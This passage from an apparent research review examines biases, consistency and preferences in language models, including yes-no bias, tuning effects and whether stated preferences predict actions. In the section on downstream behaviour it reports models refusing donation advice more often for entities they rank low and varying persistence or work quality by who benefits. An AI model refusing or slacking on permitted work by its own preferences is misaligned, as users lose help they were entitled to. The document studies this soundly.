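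The design can't separate omission bias from a bias toward the word "no", because "no" means doing nothing in both versions. A model that answered "no" to everything would get the maximum score for omission bias, so the trend could reflect either bias fading. Lee and colleagues also chose dilemmas likely to provoke inconsistent answers. They had a language model answer each dilemma from the viewpoint of five ethical theories and kept the dilemmas on which the theories supported opposite outcomes. The average rate of "no" to both versions was about 30% on the dilemmas they kept and 12% on the ones they rejected, so these figures shouldn't be compared with human rates from ordinary dilemmas.

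Omission bias shrank with model size in all three families. Bini and colleagues found that larger models became more humanlike on questions without a right answer, so if that applied to moral dilemmas, the bias should have grown. However, all six models had been tuned, and Lee and colleagues warn that differences in training data and tuning may contribute to the gap between models in the same family.

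### Separating the word from the judgment

The yes-no bias may come from something more superficial than moral judgment. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that in a yes/no question, the answer word, its position among the options and the judgment it expresses all change together. A model that answers "no" too often may favor the word "no", the last option, or rejecting whatever the question proposes.

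Huang separated these by asking ten recent models about 20 dilemmas in many versions, collecting 1.35 million answers. Some versions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Swapping the order of "yes" and "no" isolated the effect of position. Other versions replaced the two words with A and B, each standing for the affirmative answer half of the time, to test whether a model favored that answer even without the word "yes".

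Each pull has a scale from −1 to 1. Negative numbers mean a pull toward "no", toward the last option or toward the negative judgment:

| Model | Total pull with "yes" listed first | From the word | From the position | Toward a judgment, with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
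| GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoning off | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 said "no" almost regardless of the question, but this bias disappeared with neutral labels, so it came from the word "no" and its position. Luna would pass an ordinary yes-no test because its total bias is close to zero. With neutral labels, though, it tended to agree both that it approved of an action and that it opposed it. A bias toward the word "no" may offset this tendency when the labels are "yes" and "no".

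Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the pattern of pulls, and asking for reasoning changed the pattern but didn't remove it. The bias that Cheung and colleagues found therefore hasn't simply disappeared in newer models. Huang shows people's choices in the dilemmas for context but did not test people on the crossed versions, so we don't know how large the separate pulls would be in people.

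The bias toward "no" also isn't specific to moral questions. People tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the reverse in the models it tested. When English questions offered "yes" and "no" instead of a neutral A and B, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Those models were a generation old at the time, but training that made models cautious only about moral matters wouldn't explain this result.

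Yes-no tests may also exaggerate how inconsistent a model's advice is in practice. When Huang let the models state their decisions freely and had another model classify them, the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with ratings of the same actions on numerical scales. A model's judgment of a dilemma can apparently be fairly stable even when its one-word answers contradict it.

### Consistency across related questions

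An earlier study measured consistency more broadly and compared it with people's. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, had GPT-4 write questions on controversial topics such as euthanasia and uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. With translations, there were about 8,000 questions. The researchers tested whether a model took the same position in four situations:

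- when they reworded a question
- when they asked related questions on the same topic
- when it chose from a list and when it wrote a free answer
- when they translated the question between English, Chinese, German and Japanese

For each question, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to supporting and opposing the topic. They then found the distribution closest to all of the model's answers and averaged each answer's distance from it. The distance is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. With two possible positions, the average can't exceed about 0.46, the score of a model that alternates between full support and full opposition.

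They gave questions about controversial US topics to 84 people to measure consistency within a topic, and to another 81 to measure consistency across rewordings. These are the scores within topics, where lower means more consistent:

| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

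The tuned model was about 60% more inconsistent than its base version, though still more consistent than people. Its inconsistency was also uneven across topics, as people's was. Its inconsistency scores were about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, compared with about 0.2 and 0.1 for the base model. Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are at least as consistent as people, that base models are more consistent than tuned ones, and that tuned models, like people, are consistent on some topics but not others.

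The scoring favors a model that never commits itself. Here are the scores for a model's answers to two related questions, calculated with the square root of the divergence and natural logarithms, which reproduces the maximum of 0.46:

| Support in first answer | Support in second answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.07 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.46 |

The model's preferred position reverses in every row, but the score in the first row is less than a sixth of the score in the last. If base models are less confident than tuned ones, they can look more consistent even if they change sides just as often. The problem is worse when models are compared with people, because a person's answer counts as 100% or 0%. Someone who is undecided and answers yes once and no once gets the maximum score, while an equally undecided model gets almost zero. Scoring every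 model by its preferred answer alone would make the comparison fairer.

Inconsistency within a topic isn't always a mistake. Moore and colleagues note that someone can oppose euthanasia morally and still think it should be legal. Rewording a question is a purer test because it shouldn't change the answer. On this test, the base versions were again more consistent, except for Llama 3. The paper's statements about this exception conflict, but its chart caption and its contrast with other models suggest that tuning made Llama 3 more consistent across rewordings.

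The study provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because most of the smaller models tended to choose an option by its position in the list. Its models are also more than two years old, and it includes only three families with both a base and a tuned version.

### Retelling everyday dilemmas

Newer models' moral verdicts rarely change when only small details do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B who was at fault in 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues had used. Edits such as changing the weather or removing a sentence altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is about what would be expected from chance, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of unedited posts.

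Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Either the narrator told it without the forum's usual language, or a third person told it. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, because a reader might distrust a narrator defending their own behavior but accept the same facts from an outsider. The forum's language could also prompt a model to apply the forum's standards.

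The form of the request affected the models' verdicts more than the story did. The researchers asked for a verdict in different ways, including with the explanation first, and also let the models give free-form advice. The structured formats agreed in only 67.6% of cases, and all three formats in this part of the study produced the same verdict in 35.7%. The second figure probably overstates the instability, because another model sorted the free-form advice into five categories, and two human readers agreed on the category only 66.1% of the time. They agreed 88.7% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame. The sample also included equal numbers of four types of verdict, so it probably contained more unclear cases than the forum does.

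The study didn't test people on the retold stories or the different formats, so it can't show whether models are more sensitive to these changes than people are. Cheung and colleagues' results suggest that they are, at least when a question is reversed.

### Whether tuning changes bias and consistency together

In the Llama family, tuning seems to have increased both bias and inconsistency. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had omission and yes-no biases that its base model lacked, and the tuned version of Llama 3 was less consistent within topics than its base model. A bias toward "no" may have caused both results. In about 65% of the controversial US questions that Moore and colleagues wrote in English, "yes" meant support for the topic, and in most of the rest it meant opposition. A model biased toward "no" would therefore oppose euthanasia in one answer and support it in another. The same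 model would look consistent across rewordings of a single question, because rewording normally doesn't change what "yes" means.

Llama 3 roughly fits this pattern, since tuning made its answers less consistent within topics but apparently more consistent across rewordings. The explanation can't be complete, because a strong bias toward "no" on every question would also have made the answers on women's rights less consistent, and they were perfectly consistent. It might apply only where the model has no firm position. Researchers could check by wording each question so that "yes" means support half of the time and opposition the other half.

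Both results could also occur if the base models rarely gave definite answers. In that case, tuning may only have revealed contradictions that the indefinite answers had hidden. Measuring each base model's confidence would help decide between these explanations.

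## Whether the conflicting studies measure the same thing

Itzhak and colleagues found that tuning usually raises bias scores, while Binz and colleagues found that it makes models worse at predicting people's choices. Both can be true of the same model, because a bias score compares the model's answers between two conditions, while fit to human choices compares the model's answers with people's.

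### A stronger bias and a worse fit

Suppose people choose a safe option 40% of the time in a control condition and 70% in a treatment condition. An imaginary base model gives that option probabilities of 45% and 55%, respectively, and its tuned version gives it 60% and 98%. Log loss is the average negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

| | Safe option, control | Safe option, treatment | Bias score | Average log loss | Likelier option matches people's choices |
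|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.64 at best | 65% at best |
| Base model | 45% | 55% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 65% |
| Tuned model | 60% | 98% | 0.38 | 0.97 | 55% |

The tuned model's bias differs from people's by 0.08 and the base model's by 0.20, so a researcher who looked only at bias would call the tuned model more humanlike. Yet the tuned model predicts people's choices much worse than the base model does. Most of its error comes from the 30% of people who gamble in the treatment condition. It gives their choice a probability of 2%, which produces a log loss of −ln 0.02, or 3.91, for each of them.

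Besides overconfidence, a constant error in favor of one option can also worsen log loss without changing the bias score. If the tuned model gave the safe option 60% and 90%, it would favor that option by 20 points too much in both conditions. The subtraction in the bias score removes this error, so the score would be exactly 0.30, but the log loss would be 0.76, still worse than the base model's. The error also makes the safe option the more likely one in the control condition, where most people gamble, so the example reproduces Binz and colleagues' finding that tuned models' most probable answers match people's less often.

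The correlations Shapira and colleagues used would not detect this error either, because adding 20 points to every probability leaves a correlation unchanged. The base models' lead in repeated games must have another cause, such as tuned models reacting differently to particular offers or moves. So even two studies of fit can measure different failures.

The example shows only that the findings are compatible. Itzhak and colleagues had no human answers to their prompts, and Binz and colleagues didn't report bias scores. Researchers could calculate both measures for the same models and questions using any experiment in Psych-201 that has a control and a treatment condition.

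### Getting an answer out of a base model

The way researchers read a model's answer can also change which model looks more biased. If we record only the likelier option in the example, the base model's answer is the gamble in the control condition and the safe option in the treatment condition, for a bias score of 1.00. The tuned model's answer is the safe option in both, for a score of zero. This reverses the order of the two models, although their probabilities haven't changed. Using hundreds of varied prompts makes such scores less extreme, but they still measure how often the top answer changes rather than how far the probabilities move.

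Itzhak and colleagues recorded one top answer per prompt, using written text for tuned models and corrected probabilities for base models. Shapira and colleagues used probabilities throughout. Valencia-Clavijo (2025) also used probabilities in *Anchors in the Machine* and found mostly humanlike anchoring in six open models, with large differences between them. The effect sizes in these studies aren't directly comparable.

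Base models are difficult to test because they answer a question only if an answer is a likely continuation of the text. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with a data record that broke off where the decision belonged. Base models then put about 90% of their probability on the allowed answers, compared with less than 10% when the prompts had plainer endings.

Rescaling the probabilities can hide how rarely a model would give either answer. If a model gives "accept" 6%, "reject" 4% and everything else 90%, rescaling turns the first two into 60% and 40%, which looks like an ordinary mild preference. Shapira and colleagues screened out such cases, and 4 of their 14 alternative prompts left too few usable pairs of models to test. Their result for base models therefore holds for formats that base models can handle.

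In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière use the term "auxiliary oversight" for a related mistake, concluding that a model lacks an ability when a secondary demand of the task kept the model from showing it. The same mistake is possible with biases. A model that can't handle the task's format has no chance to show a bias, so its score of zero is closer to missing data than to evidence of good judgment.

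A positive control, a condition in which a working test should detect an effect, helps tell the two apart. Valencia-Clavijo included one for anchoring. For the decoy effect, researchers could ask the model to choose between two phones, one of which is both cheaper and better. If a base model doesn't reliably choose that phone, its decoy score is little evidence of bias. Putting example questions in the prompt can help base models with the format, but it can also change the bias being measured, as the jump in Mistral's certainty score showed.

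### Positions, averages and small sets of questions

Showing the options in every order stops a position preference from favoring one option overall, but the preference still shrinks the bias score. Suppose a model has a bias of 0.30 when its answer depends on the options' content, but on 80% of prompts it picks the last option regardless of content. With two options in balanced order, those prompts contribute nothing to the score, so the measured bias is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. If tuning cut the share of such prompts to 10%, the score would rise to 0.27, even though the bias on the other prompts would still be 0.30.

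Averaging can hide clear effects that run in opposite directions. Flan-T5's two decoy scores, −0.18 and 0.20, average 0.01, which would make the model look unbiased. The same can happen when averaging across model families. In Itzhak and colleagues' later paper, instruction tuning lowered the certainty score by 0.13 in OLMo and raised it by 0.08 in T5, so the average change was close to zero.

Many studies also use very few distinct questions. Suppose the true size of a bias varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3. Even if researchers measured each question perfectly, the standard error of the average would be 0.3 divided by the square root of the number of questions:

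| Distinct questions | Standard error of the average bias |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.02 |

Bini and colleagues used only six preference questions, and Knipper and colleagues built all their prompts for eight biases from 220 templates. Two careful studies of one model could easily differ by 0.2 just because they chose different questions.

### Size, training and missing base models

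When studies compare small and large models, the models often differ in training too. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* shows how much training can matter. The study gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, then correlated each model's choices with people's and with those of an imaginary agent that always maximizes expected payoff. The leading reasoning models correlated with this agent at 0.86 or more, and the conversational ones at less than 0.5. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct fell in the conversational group, but a version trained for mathematical reasoning fell in the reasoning group. A study that compared a small conversational model with a large reasoning model could mistake the effect of training for an effect of size.

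Among the open models, the larger ones tended to be closer both to people and to the payoff maximizer. This sounds impossible, because people's choices correlated with the maximizer's at only 0.14. But two patterns that are nearly unrelated can both resemble a third. Given a correlation of 0.14 between them, a model could correlate with each at up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.14}{2}} \approx 0.75$$

If a small model answers erratically, its answers correlate with neither the rational answers nor human ones, so answering more consistently can bring it closer to both. A model can therefore become more rational and more humanlike at the same time, and a study that measures only one of these doesn't show whether the other changed.

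Outside researchers can't use the largest commercial models to separate the effects of size and tuning, because they don't have the base versions. All 120 pairs in Shapira and colleagues' study consist of open models. Even open families are becoming less useful for this purpose. Binz and colleagues note that the latest Qwen generations have no base models in the larger sizes.

### Two explanations for the lottery result

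Shapira and colleagues attribute tuned models' 62 wins out of 90 on the lottery problems to a normative shift, in which tuning moves predictions toward the choices that theory recommends. But Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that tuning gives models a humanlike certainty effect, which could also improve the predictions, so the win count can't show which explanation is right.

They differ when the better bet on paper isn't the one people like. Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. A shift toward expected value should lower a tuned model's probability for the sure $3,000, and an acquired certainty effect should raise it. Researchers could look for both tendencies across the 1,001 problems by fitting

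$$p_{\text{tuned}} - p_{\text{base}} = a + b\,(EV_A - EV_B) + c\,S$$

Here p is the probability that a model gives to option A, EV is expected value, and S is 1 if only A is certain, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. A positive b would indicate a shift toward the option with the higher expected value, a positive c would indicate a shift toward the certain option, and both could be positive. The analysis should also account for the probability that the base model gives to A. Otherwise, tuned models could seem to have changed their preferences when tuning had only pushed their probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

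A positive c still wouldn't prove a certainty effect, because consistently cautious people also prefer sure things. Researchers would need to repeat each choice with both chances divided by four and see whether the preference switches.

Prospect theory allows a more general version of this test. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* fits each model's choices with one parameter for attitude to risk, one for the distortion of probabilities (γ), and others for decisiveness. In a common version of the theory, a chance p receives the weight

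$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is 0.61, an 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.61, while chances of 25% and 20% get 0.29 and 0.26. Even if we count money at face value, the certainty effect appears:

| Choice | Value of smaller prize, γ = 0.61 | Value of larger prize, γ = 0.61 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
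| Sure $3,000 or 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,000 | 2,430 | Smaller |
| 25% chance of $3,000 or 20% chance of $4,000 | 872 | 1,043 | Larger |

If tuning makes models more normative, the probability-weighting parameter γ should move closer to 1. If tuning teaches them the certainty effect, γ should fall further below 1. Estimating γ for base and tuned versions of the same models, on enough problems, would test this directly.

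Tuned models may also just understand the lotteries better. Problems in which one lottery is better in every respect would test this, since a model that often picks the worse lottery doesn't understand the question.

A shift toward normative choices wouldn't always improve predictions of human choices, either. The gambles in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* resemble classic problems on which people depart from expected value, and on these gambles the reasoning models resembled people less than the conversational models did. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, but it suggests that the same change in a model can improve its fit to people on one set of lotteries and worsen it on another.

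### Thorstad's defense of apparent biases

All these comparisons assume that a model is wrong to shift its answer in a bias test. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that some of these shifts are reasonable. He counts a model's behavior as a bias only if the same behavior in a person would violate a genuine standard of good reasoning.

A buyer who offers more for a house with a higher listing price is learning from evidence, because listing prices carry information about value. Anchoring on a number is a bias only if the number is arbitrary or the person gives it more weight than it deserves.

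Thorstad applies this to an experiment in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*. The researchers asked two code-writing models to solve programming problems and put a misleading function before each problem. This "anchor" contained up to eight lines of the correct solution, followed by wrong lines, such as an instruction to print a value instead of returning it. The models made more mistakes and often copied the wrong lines.

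Thorstad replies that code containing part of the right answer is relevant, so the researchers would have to show that the models relied on it too much. He adds that the models had learned mostly from prompts that weren't meant to mislead, so it was reasonable for them to treat the code as helpful. He also points out that the results contain no evidence of how the models reached their answers, so they can't show that the models started from the anchor and adjusted too little.

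He defends belief bias in a similar way. If a person takes a reasoning question to be about what is probably true, it makes sense to consider how plausible the conclusion is. This defense is harder to apply to Itzhak and colleagues' results, because their prompts asked whether each argument was "logically valid".

The best reply to Thorstad on anchoring is to test models with numbers that can't be evidence, such as the slot machine result that Owusu and Feldman gave before asking about Gandhi's age. Base models' estimates still moved toward such numbers almost every time. Thorstad could answer that people rarely mention pointless numbers, so it is reasonable for a model to treat them as relevant. That may explain how the tendency arises, but the prompt includes the number's source, and a person who let such a number sway an estimate would be biased under the definitions Thorstad quotes.

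Owusu and Feldman also found that models shift more when they are unsure. Uncertainty is a good reason to rely more on a real hint, but it doesn't make it reasonable to shift toward a slot machine's result.

When an anchor is relevant, researchers can test for the overuse that Thorstad asks them to prove. If a model's unaided estimates and the anchors have independent errors with no systematic lean, the most accurate combination gives the anchor a weight of

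$$\frac{v_m}{v_m + v_a}$$

where v<sub>m</sub> is the variance of the model's errors and v<sub>a</sub> is the variance of the anchors' errors. With variances of 100 and 300, the weight is 0.25. A model that would have said 60 should then move to 65 after seeing an anchor of 80. Moving to 70 would be overuse, and moving to 62 would be underuse. An ordinary bias score counts all three as anchoring.

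Instruction tuning trains models to use the information in the prompt. If a tuned model responds more to useful hints, its anchoring score could rise even as its judgment improves.

Thorstad also cites the suggestion that an apparent bias is more likely to be a rational response to the problem when very different reasoners share it. Language models are poor evidence that a bias is rational in this way, since they learned from human writing and could have copied the mistake. Thorstad doesn't claim that every alleged bias is reasonable, and in a summary of an earlier version of the paper he accepted that one study had good evidence of framing effects in language models and that those effects were undesirable.

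### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could resolve much of the conflict by giving the same questions to people and to a saved copy of a model from every stage of training, then calculating both bias and fit. A change in the two measures after a given stage would have a fairly clear meaning:

| Bias score | Log loss on human choices | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves closer to people's | Falls | The model has become more like people in both respects |
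| Moves closer to people's | Rises | The model has gained a human bias but become overconfident or shifted its overall preference |
| Moves from people's toward zero | Rises | Training has replaced human shortcuts with more consistent answers |
| Moves from above people's toward theirs | Falls | The earlier version exaggerated the bias |

The models for such an experiment already exist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B that all come from one base model. Three are stages of the Think model, three are stages of the Instruct model, and six went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture. Testing those six would show whether rewards change a bias when the model has had no instruction tuning or DPO. The experiment needs both the Think and Instruct versions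 because stages with the same name can use different data. For example, DPO on an assistant's conduct gave OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct a preference for harmless options, but DPO on the quality of reasoning didn't do so in OLMo 3 32B Think.

Separating the effect of size from that of tuning requires models of several sizes that went through the same training stages. Gupta and colleagues did this for misleading cues in OLMo models. On one set of questions, the final reinforcement learning stage increased the effect of the cues by 0.074 in the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.015 in the 13-billion and 0.031 in the 32-billion, so there was no steady trend with size. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue both before and after that stage, which keeps a weak model from being mistaken for an unbiased one. But this left a different number of questions for each size (212, 244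 and 305), so a fair comparison would also need a set that all sizes can answer.

Every version of a model should get the same text with the same ending, in both option orders. Researchers should record the probability of each option and the probability left over for other text. For a reasoning model, they could sample several chains of reasoning, read the probabilities after each one, and average them. They should repeat the test in a second format, because the format can change which training stage seems responsible. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, reinforcement learning did not change the Instruct model's preference for harmlessness in plain text but raised it further in a format that left the user's turn open.

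The benchmark in Itzhak and colleagues' later paper has 200 scenarios per bias, which is a reasonable number to aim for. New questions would reduce the risk that models reproduce answers from their training data. Repeating the instruction tuning with several random seeds would show which differences between stages are larger than chance would produce.

The human data need not be enormous. If people choose the safe option about 40% of the time in one condition and 70% in the other, and n people answer in each, the standard error of the human bias is

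$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 1,100 independent answers per condition. Spread over 200 questions, that is only about six people for each version of a question. That would be enough to estimate the average bias across the questions, but not to compare people and models on any single one. Testing whether a model predicts which questions produce the strongest biases would take many more people.

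Researchers could run this experiment now on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Extending it to the largest commercial models would require the companies to release the base models and intermediate checkpoints, or to run the tests themselves.

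## What consistency and bias show about trained values

An experiment that followed bias and fit through every stage of training would show when a model's answers change, but not what the model values. A value here means a lasting tendency to favor some outcomes over others, one that guides choices in many situations, including new ones and ones that call for action. People have drawn four different conclusions about such values from the results on consistency and bias:

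- Consistent preferences that strengthen with scale show a value system forming in the model.
- Humanlike biases after tuning show that training copies the choices of human writers and raters, flaws included.
- A shift toward normative answers shows that training instills what raters approve of, not what people do.
- Sensitivity to wording shows that models have no stable values and only respond to cues.

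### Consistent preferences as a value system

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model has values in a meaningful sense when one utility function accounts for its choices, and that this becomes more common as models become more capable. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) rely on a version of this claim in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*. They study welfare-like behavior that varies with how well a model represents itself as doing at its goals. They expect this behavior to become more robust because they think coherence improves with scale and with explicit training.

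Their evidence for scale comes from Mazeika and colleagues, from research into models' awareness of their own dispositions, and from a study by Ren and colleagues in which measures of a model's wellbeing agreed more closely in more capable models. They also cite Ajayi and colleagues, who found that reasoning reduces incoherence, but don't mention the study's conclusion that consistency doesn't grow with capability. Their evidence on explicit training includes work in which researchers train models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. That work shows that people can train consistency into a model, not that consistency emerges with size.

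*AI Revealed Preferences* gives the claim about scale some independent support. It tested 20 models, which had to perform the tasks they chose, and the more capable ones had fewer preference cycles. But those models also had stronger preferences, which alone can reduce cycles. The paper cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence.

Consistency on a fixed set of questions may not extend to new ones. Ajayi and colleagues checked this with the ladder test, and the results depended heavily on the subject. With reasoning on, an average of 89% of the curves for outcomes about life and species never dipped, compared with 39% for personal freedom. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Some of this difference may be an artifact, because an outcome that saves lives could beat every alternative at every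 step, which would produce a flat curve, and flat curves pass the test.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. This could make a model inconsistent even if every writer it learned from was consistent. Suppose a third of writers rank three outcomes A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that always gave the majority's answer would therefore have cyclic preferences.

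A consistent ranking may also belong to the character a model is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple predictor to read preferences from a model's internal activations. In Gemma 3 27B, its predictions correlated at about 0.87 with utilities it was not trained on. It also worked for other personas, including some with preferences opposite to the default assistant's. The model seems to have a general way of representing the current character's preferences, so a value system measured in the assistant may not hold for other personas.

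Anyone who wants a model's values to hold across situations should therefore be careful about relying on a single measurement. A low cycle rate is good evidence that the model will rank the same outcomes similarly next time, but weaker evidence of how it will rank outcomes on a new subject or under another persona.

### From stated preferences to actions

If consistent preferences are values, they should also affect what a model does. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this on five leading models, which they don't name. They first asked each model to choose between pairs drawn from 72 entities that could receive donations. They then looked for the same preferences in separate conversations:

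| Behavior | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing a $100,000 donation | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | More accurate for preferred entities in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
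| Completing complex tasks as an agent | No significant effect |

The correlations are highest where the behavior most resembles answering the original question. Advising someone to donate to one of two charities is nearly the same as stating which charity you prefer, so the top row is weak evidence that preferences guide action. The refusals are better evidence, because nobody asked the models to refuse more often for entities they ranked low. On the reading questions, some models were more accurate for preferred entities, but only slightly.

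In Zhou and Ackerman's writing contest, models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly, which supports the same conclusion. But they also ran a version in which winning would fund something harmful. The models' work then beat work written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, so a sponsor's cause can affect quality. The researchers chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to reject. In the main experiment, by contrast, three of the four sets of outcomes were about saving lives, so the lower-ranked option was usually still a good cause, and the models may have had too little reason to work less hard for it.

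*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when models acted as agents on a task leading to a donation, how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. A preference could affect persistence without affecting the success rate or the quality of the finished work.

Strategic games can also test whether the preferences a model expresses predict how it acts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict how the models would play the final round of games. A final round has no later moves to plan for, so differences in planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the models obtained for themselves.

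Other studies compare abstract values with choices in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial gaps between the two in six models, using a dataset of 14,784 actions linked to values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that explicit reasoning didn't close the gap between the values models stated and the dialogue they wrote. Reasoning can evidently make a model's choices more consistent with one another without making its behavior match its stated values.

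The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends on which answers researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation between its stated values and its choices was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions about values, because the researchers then ranked the values using only the comparisons on which it took a side.

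When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas as well, many models' correlations fell to zero or below, because the models chose a side too rarely to produce a reliable ranking. More capable models had higher correlations only when neutral answers were allowed for the values but not for the dilemmas. So whether stated values predict choices better at larger scale depends on where neutral answers are allowed.

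These dilemmas are still hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* criticizes an earlier study on this ground, noting that a model faces no consequences when it says it would divert a trolley. To learn how a model will act, a developer needs to observe it doing tasks, with the preferred and less-preferred outcomes randomly assigned.

### A link to choice that appears during preference training

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) studied how training connects a model's internal states to its choices. Valence is how good or bad a state is. They had models process passages about pleasant and unpleasant feelings, then subtracted the average activations for the unpleasant passages from the average for the pleasant ones to get a direction for valence. Adding this direction to a model's activations, a technique called steering, makes its writing more positive, and subtracting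 it makes it more negative.

In each conversation, a model wrote six passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers steered it only during the passages about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. Models tended to choose the zone they had written about under positive steering.

That could be because the passages about that zone sounded nicer. So in a second version, the model wrote everything without steering, and the researchers steered it only while it reprocessed the finished text. The text was now the same in all conditions, and only the stored results of the model's earlier computation differed. The steering still affected the choice in most of the seven models tested.

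Berg and Kaiser then compared four saved versions of OLMo-2-32B. The effect was small in the base model, somewhat larger after instruction tuning, and close to its final size after DPO. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, reduced it slightly. The direction for valence hardly changed across the four versions. The researchers conclude that DPO taught the model to use a distinction between good and bad that it already had.

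Jhaveri and colleagues describe this as the most direct developmental evidence for growing coherence. It is relevant to how training produces preferences, but it doesn't measure coherence, because a choice can depend strongly on an internal state and still conflict with the model's other choices.

The base model's result is also hard to interpret. Every version read passages that the final model had written under steering, and the base model showed little preference even for the zone with the more pleasant descriptions. It may therefore not have treated the last question as a choice, and a test in a format that suits base models would help. The experiment was also limited to one model family and 80 runs per version.

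Another result suggests that the steering made a zone look good or bad to whoever was choosing, rather than giving the models a memory of their own feelings to act on. In all three models tested, applying the steering to passages about visits by a person called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as applying it to passages about the model's own visits. It also changed the models' predictions about Sam, who had visited neither zone.

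### Copying raters or bringing out older patterns

Itzhak and colleagues worry that tuning passes on human biases. If models copy these biases from raters, changing the raters should change the biases, and a base model that can handle the task shouldn't already have them. If tuning instead brings out patterns learned in pretraining, the biases should appear even when the tuning data contains no biased judgments, and should differ between base models tuned on the same data.

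The cross-tuning results and the work on misleading cues favor the second explanation for the effects they tested, but they don't show that every preference comes from pretraining. *The Value Axis* (2026) used DPO to train 50 models to favor an assigned word. The models picked that word 27% of the time before training, close to the chance rate of 25%, and 88% afterward. Preference training can therefore install an arbitrary preference when the data consistently rewards it. Berg and Kaiser's results suggest an intermediate case, in which the model already represents a distinction and training teaches it to act on that distinction.

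One might expect copying to produce biases no stronger than the raters' own, in which case the chatbots' exaggerated omission bias would count against it. But preference training can exaggerate what it copies. If 60% of raters prefer one kind of answer, the usual scoring model gives it a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under the formula Shapira and colleagues use, with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer by

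$$\exp\left(\frac{0.41}{0.1}\right) \approx 60$$

A model that started at 50% would end at about 98%. A bias stronger than people's is therefore compatible with copying raters.

Models can also pick up a bias from a description of it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one condition, they told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The larger amount is enough to explain that preference, but the models then favored Tenits in their own choices.

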